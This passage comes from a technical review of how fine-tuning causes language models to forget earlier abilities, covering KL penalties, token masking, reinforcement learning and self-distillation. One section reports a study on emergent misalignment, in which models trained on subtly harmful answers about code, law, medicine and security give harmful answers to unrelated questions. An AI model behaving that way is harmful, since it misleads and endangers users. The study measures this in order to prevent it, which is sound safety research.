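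Larger models had higher scores to lose, but Riemer and colleagues point out that the proportion lost also rose, from 19% to 31%. That comparison exaggerates the trend, because guessing scores about 25% on two of the six benchmarks and 50% on another, and a weak model is unlikely to lose the larger share of its score that guessing would earn. If guessing accounts for 20 points of the average, the four models, from smallest to largest, lost 33%, 38%, 37% and 43% of the rest, which is a weaker upward trend. A learning rate chosen for the 3-billion-parameter model may also have been too high for the 14-billion-parameter one. Most models in *Forgetting in Language Models* had at most 46 million parameters, so its finding may not apply to models this large.

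### Penalising selected tokens

A KL penalty on every token also restricts changes on the tokens that the model should learn. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, apply it only to the 20% of tokens in each batch where the model is most uncertain (highest entropy) and the 20% where it has moved furthest from the original model (highest KL divergence). These groups overlap and together cover about 27% of tokens. At those tokens, the model is no longer trained to imitate the training answer (*masking*), and the loss instead contains the KL penalty and a bonus for keeping entropy high.

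They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 3,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four sets of competition problems. Averaging the four sets gives these success rates for a single attempt:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.0% | 39.1% |
| Masking only | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Masking and KL penalty | 39.6% | 40.8% |
| Masking and entropy bonus | 38.6% | 40.2% |
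| Masking, KL penalty and entropy bonus | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| KL penalty and entropy bonus on all tokens, no masking | 39.2% | 40.5% |

Adding the KL penalty to masking alone made almost no difference, but adding it when the entropy bonus was already present raised both models' scores by about 3 points. The bonus rewards a model for spreading its probability over more words, and the penalty probably limits that spread to words to which the original model gave a reasonable probability. In this method, the KL penalty seems useful mainly for limiting the effect of the entropy bonus.

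Choosing the right tokens also mattered. When Liu and colleagues masked a random 10% of tokens and kept the other two terms, the smaller model scored 35.0% on one of the competitions, compared with 45.7% with the full method. But three of the four competition sets contain only 30 problems each, so differences of a point or two in the table could easily be due to chance.

Two rival methods changed the models' weights even less but generally scored lower, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that small changes are not enough. They tested the models on mathematics and the use of software tools, but did not test whether the models kept their other abilities.

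### Limiting the spread of bad behaviour

Fine-tuning can also cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tested whether a KL penalty would prevent this. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, and computed the penalty on those same examples.

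Another language model then judged answers to 24 general questions and to 30 questions from the training domain. Averaged over the four datasets, the share of misaligned answers was:

| Penalty weight λ | General questions | Training domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 2.3% |

At λ = 0.03, the penalty cut the spread to general questions by 43% but the narrow behaviour by only 4%. At 0.1, the setting Kaczér and colleagues chose, it cut the spread by about 90% and the narrow behaviour by almost half. The reduction in spread was similar in a 32-billion-parameter model. The narrow behaviour is harmful in these datasets, but Kaczér and colleagues use it to measure whether the model can still learn what its trainer wants.

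The original model was already well behaved, and the penalty kept the fine-tuned model close to it. This is enough to explain the result without a bottleneck.

#### What the penalty cost

To test how much the penalty limits learning, Kaczér and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with the symbols swapped, for example with + meaning multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached between 30% and 38% accuracy on three versions of this task. With the penalty at 0.1, accuracy stayed between 0% and 1%, the same as before training. The penalty blocked learning here because the task conflicted with what the model had already learned. It helped on arithmetic with the usual symbols, which fit the model's earlier training, raising accuracy to 48% from the 37% reached by ordinary fine-tuning.

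The loss as written should not have completely prevented the model from learning the new answer. If the original model gives that answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, and fine-tuning can set the probability freely, the loss at λ = 0.1 is lowest when the probability is about 97%. The KL term may have been on a larger scale than the formula implies, for instance if the code summed it over tokens but averaged the ordinary loss. A weight recommended in one study may therefore be far too strong or too weak in another.

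The penalty impaired learning less on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Five later runs without the penalty averaged 40.7% and varied little, but the penalised result comes from a single run. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 90.7% accuracy without a penalty, 87.7% with a penalty weight of 0.1 and 78.3% with a weight of 0.3. With a weight of 1.0, it scored 61.3%, which was lower than before training.

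Mixing in 5% harmless examples, a form of replay, removed 87% of the spread in the 7-billion-parameter model, left the narrow behaviour almost intact and did not prevent the model from learning the swapped symbols. But the models still gave many incoherent answers to general questions, up to 26% after training on the security data. With the KL penalty, the share of incoherent answers was about 2% or less on all four datasets.

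#### Less spread or less learning

The penalty may reduce the spread of bad behaviour partly by making the model learn less overall. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports testing 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one domain. No schedule gave better behaviour on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. Kaczér and colleagues also describe an experiment by Turner and colleagues in which a KL penalty produced a model that misbehaved only in the training domain. That model had a higher training loss, and its bad behaviour spread readily after a little more training without the penalty.

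At λ = 0.03 the narrow behaviour was almost unchanged, which seems to suggest that the penalty separates the narrow lesson from the broad one rather than only delaying the spread. But the judge only counts answers that cross a threshold, so two models can have the same share of bad answers even if one fits the training data less closely. Comparing models with and without the penalty at the same training loss would show which explanation is right.

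## Whether distance from the original model predicts forgetting

If a KL penalty reduces forgetting because it keeps a model close to its starting point, models that stay close for other reasons should also forget less. Researchers have tested this by comparing many training runs. Distance from the original model correlated very closely with forgetting in a small experiment with digits and fairly well in one set of language models. Later studies of language models found a weaker correlation, and in some cases none.

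### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely and the others less likely. The paper used GRPO without the KL penalty that usually accompanies it.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model, trained to pick up a can. For each task, they tested many training settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on unrelated tests. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting,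 and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss on those tests.

Two differences between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning might explain this. In GRPO, the model learns from its own current answers (*on-policy* data), and it also learns from wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, a version of GRPO that ignored the wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as the full method. An imitation method that added wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit therefore seems to come from the on-policy data.

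In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models. When Llama-3.1-8B learned arithmetic puzzles by imitating a larger model, it gained 25.5 points on the puzzles and lost 36.4 on other tests. With GRPO it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing. Their GRPO included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports no large drop in performance without the penalty.

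### One curve for many runs

To find out what forgetting depends on, Shenfeld and colleagues used a task that took little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing.

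Many output distributions are perfectly accurate on this digit task. Suppose the original network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 16% for some even digit, and the odd labels 20% between them. One supervised dataset labeled every even digit "0". A network that learns those labels moves 2.64 bits from the original by the usual measure, KL(fine-tuned ‖ original). A network that spreads its probability equally over the five even labels is just as accurate and moves only 0.32 bits.

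Forgetting followed KL along a single curve for supervised and reinforcement learning alike. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), more than any other measure of change:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), on the digits | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned ‖ original), on the digits | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities, on the digits | 0.80 |
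| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information on the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weight change, unweighted | 0.34 |

KL and forgetting both tend to grow as training continues, so they would be somewhat correlated whatever causes forgetting. But changes in weights and activations also grow with longer training, and they predicted forgetting much less well than KL did.

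Shenfeld and colleagues then manipulated the distance directly by choosing labels that minimised KL. These labels keep the original network's proportions among the correct answers and drop the wrong ones. Networks trained on them with supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on labels from a network that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting, which suggests that forgetting depended more on the outputs the network learned than on the training method.

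In the language models, the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates. They acknowledge that they cannot explain how a shift on the new task damages old abilities. Measuring the shift on the new task is more practical because nobody can list everything a language model could do before the new training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) instead measures KL on the old tasks, which is closer to measuring forgetting.

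### The two directions of KL

The best predictor in the table, KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), reverses the usual penalty, KL(fine-tuned ‖ original). The two can differ greatly when a model abandons an answer. Suppose the original model splits its probability evenly between two answers, and the fine-tuned model gives one of them only 0.1%. The usual penalty is 0.99 bits, and it stays below 1 bit however rare that answer becomes. KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) is 3.98 bits and has no upper limit. The usual penalty is therefore small when a model drops old answers but large when it adds new ones.

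For small changes, the two directions give nearly the same value because both reduce to the same quadratic form. They also predicted forgetting almost equally well in the digit experiment, so that result gives developers little reason to reverse the penalty.

The theory of why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model uses the distance in its usual direction. Suppose the original model gives one correct answer a probability of 30%, another correct answer 10% and a wrong answer 60%. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling gives the correct answers probabilities of 75% and 25%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the closest distribution to the original that is always correct. They conclude that reinforcement learning, which repeatedly filters the model's answers, ends at the closest successful policy that the network can represent.

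Their proof assumes that the network fully fits the filtered answers in every round, whereas real training takes small gradient steps. These steps raise the probability of a likely correct answer faster than that of a rare one. If they act directly on the logits in this example, the two correct answers reach about 95% and 4% by the time the model is right 99% of the time. This model is 1.47 bits from the original. The minimum for the same success rate is 1.24 bits, and a model that learned only the rarer answer would be 3.2 bits away. So reinforcement learning stays fairly close to the original without reaching the minimum distance, which may be why the specially chosen digit labels did better.

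*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at any fixed success rate, the same policy is closest to the original in both directions of KL divergence. The direction does affect how far away the other policies are.

### Looser results in language models

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on two small language models, measuring KL in the same direction as Shenfeld and colleagues. Each model learned three tasks by three methods: imitating its own correct answers, written before training began, imitating a larger model's answers, and reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the KL and then the average number of points lost on other tests:

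| Model and new task | Own earlier answers | Larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
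| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

The overall correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only 27% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But between the two kinds of imitation, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. Comparisons between tasks are even less reliable. The Qwen model lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0, while the Llama model lost nothing at 70.6. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, which adds some noise.

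The first column also complicates the advice to train on nearby answers. Training on their own correct answers moved these models a long way, even though such answers come from the closest distribution that is always correct, as the specially chosen digit labels do. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones for two epochs, so the models probably fitted those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. When the model wrote new answers at the start of every epoch, little or no forgetting remained.

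Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the rule on models that learned from documents. With invented news stories, the correlation between KL and forgetting was positive in all four comparisons, from 0.22 to 0.54. With biomedical texts, it ranged from −0.55 to 0.39, and three of the four values were negative. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. Fine-tuning on the biomedical texts also caused less forgetting, so there was less variation to explain. The study doesn't confirm the rule for documents, but it is too small to refute it.

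Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly damaged instruction following, mathematics and coding, the skills the models had gained most recently, in post-training. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the post-trained model's score is used to calculate both the gain and the loss. Even so, developers cannot use a single number for distance to identify which abilities are at risk.

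### The target of training

KL is also used in this debate to describe training itself, as the distance between a model and its *target* rather than its original. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(target ‖ model). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(model ‖ target), where the target is the original model with extra probability on rewarded answers. A model can do well on the second objective while covering only part of the target, so one might expect reinforcement learning to cause more forgetting.

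Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves. When the model was a single curve that had to move towards the new task, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than imitation, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old task compared with 0.64. When the model had one curve for old behaviour and another for new, the result reversed. Imitation took probability from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap, while reinforcement learning moved the new curve towards the new task and left the old one almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was further away.

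*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves theorems about the two-curve model. Suppose the old and new behaviours do not overlap, and let w be the share of probability the model puts on the old one. When the model is trained only to imitate new data, that share adds log₂(1/(1 − w)) bits to the loss. The addition is 2 bits when w is 75%, 1 bit at 50% and nothing at zero, so training erases the old behaviour even if the model represents it perfectly. In the paper's version of reinforcement learning, the target retains a fixed share of the old behaviour, and so does the best model.

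They also bound how much the old behaviour itself drifts. The bound shrinks as the two curves overlap less. The overlap is e^(−δ²/8), where δ is the separation between the curves in standard deviations, so it is 0.61 at a separation of 2, 0.14 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8.

The theorems differ in both the direction of KL and the target, and the target explains the difference in w. When the curves do not overlap, the best w equals the share of old behaviour in the target, whichever direction of KL is used, so it is zero for a target with only new behaviour and 75% for a target that is 75% old. Replay adds old behaviour to the target of supervised fine-tuning, so with 10% old examples the best w is 10%.

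In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty puts the old behaviour into the target. The theory therefore doesn't explain why reinforcement learning forgets so little *without* a penalty. It also doesn't model prompts, so old and new answers compete for the same probability. A language model can make a headline more likely after one prompt without making the answer to another prompt less likely.

In *self-distillation*, the model writes its own answers, but the target probabilities for each token come from a copy of the model that also sees a solution or other feedback. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that one such method retains old behaviour in their mathematical model if the demonstrations are strong enough.

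Wang and colleagues found that another self-distillation method forgot far more than GRPO. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, the self-distilled model solved 56.4% of competition mathematics problems, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% before training. By the end of the last stage, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score had dropped from 48.9% before training to 9.9%. GRPO, trained without a KL penalty, finished above the original model in every category.

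Wang and colleagues explain this by arguing that the better-informed copy favours a particular way of answering. In the earlier example, the original model gives the two correct answers 30% and 10% of the time. A model with an 80% success rate could keep their proportions, at 60% and 20%, and be 0.48 bits from the original. If the copy favours the rarer answer, the model might end at 10% and 70%, with the same success rate but a distance of 1.49 bits. Wang and colleagues prove a general formula for this extra distance, but to conclude that it causes more forgetting, they have to assume the rule that KL predicts forgetting.

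The comparison has a serious flaw, because the listed settings give self-distillation ten times GRPO's learning rate and four times as many questions per step. Either difference could make a model move further from the original and forget more. Another test fits the distance account better. In it, the self-distilled mathematics model kept only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix, with the size of those changes halved. Its score on logic puzzles recovered from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the original model's 81.6%, and it still solved 50.2% of the competition problems.

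### Facts that a model still stores

Palit and colleagues attribute the recoverable collapse in recall described earlier to a shift in activations that is common to all the old facts. If the answers to the new facts come from one part of the vocabulary, fine-tuning shifts the activations for every fact in a direction that favours those answers.

Suppose the correct answer to an old question has a logit of 5, and the next-highest old answer and the highest new answer each have 2. If the shift adds 6 to the new answer's logit, it rises to 8 and the model gives that answer. The correct answer's logit is still 3 above the other old answer's, so subtracting the shift makes the model answer correctly again. In a transformer trained on invented biographies, subtracting the average change in the logits removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline.

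Further training can undo the shift. The network rescales its activations to a fixed size, so a large common component leaves less room for the differences between facts. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the common component interferes with them too, so training shrinks it.

In the language model OLMo 2 1B, this recovery happened only when the new facts were arbitrary, such as invented people with randomly chosen employers. With real products and their manufacturers, the type of product partly predicts the type of company, so the shift stays useful and the old facts did not return on their own. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the strongest direction also lowered recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned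 these, the edited model recalled more old facts than an unedited model with the same accuracy on the new ones.

The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to whether it blocks recall of old facts. The result also complicates any explanation based on what a model retains, because during the collapse the weights still store the old facts and the activations still distinguish them, but the model no longer outputs them. A KL penalty acts on outputs, so it could prevent this loss of access without preserving any more information inside the model. The benchmark scores of Riemer and colleagues cannot show how much of the forgetting they prevented was loss of access. Palit and colleagues studied only factual recall in one pre-trained language model.

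### Distance and the bottleneck account

None of these studies estimates I(X;Z), and the codeword example showed that distance from the original model is a different quantity. A strong correlation between KL and forgetting would therefore support viewing the original model as a prior more directly than it would support viewing the penalty as compression.

A measurement in *RL's Razor* supports the same conclusion. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after fine-tuning, using a score that is 1 when the relationships between neighbouring paragraphs are unchanged. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning to similar accuracy. The reinforcement learning models, which forgot less, had largely kept the old representation, presumably including much of its irrelevant detail.

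The prior view still has to explain why KL on new prompts should predict the loss of old abilities. For small weight changes, the relationship depends on how the Fisher matrices for the old and new prompts compare. If training mostly moves the weights in directions where the two matrices are roughly proportional, KL on the new task will track forgetting, but at a different rate for each task. That would fit both the single curve for digits and the poor comparisons between tasks in Chen and colleagues' results. In the simplest version of this idea, weight changes weighted by the *old* task's Fisher information should predict forgetting best, but their R² in the digit experiment was only 0.58. The changes may have been too large for the quadratic approximation.

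A model can also forget less without learning less from its new data. Padmanabhan and colleagues hid the earlier sentences of each document from the model and trained it to match the predictions of the original model, which could see them. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 44.2% of questions about the news stories correctly, compared with 40.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its score on hard mathematics problems fell from 49.9% to 44.3%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 24.5%.
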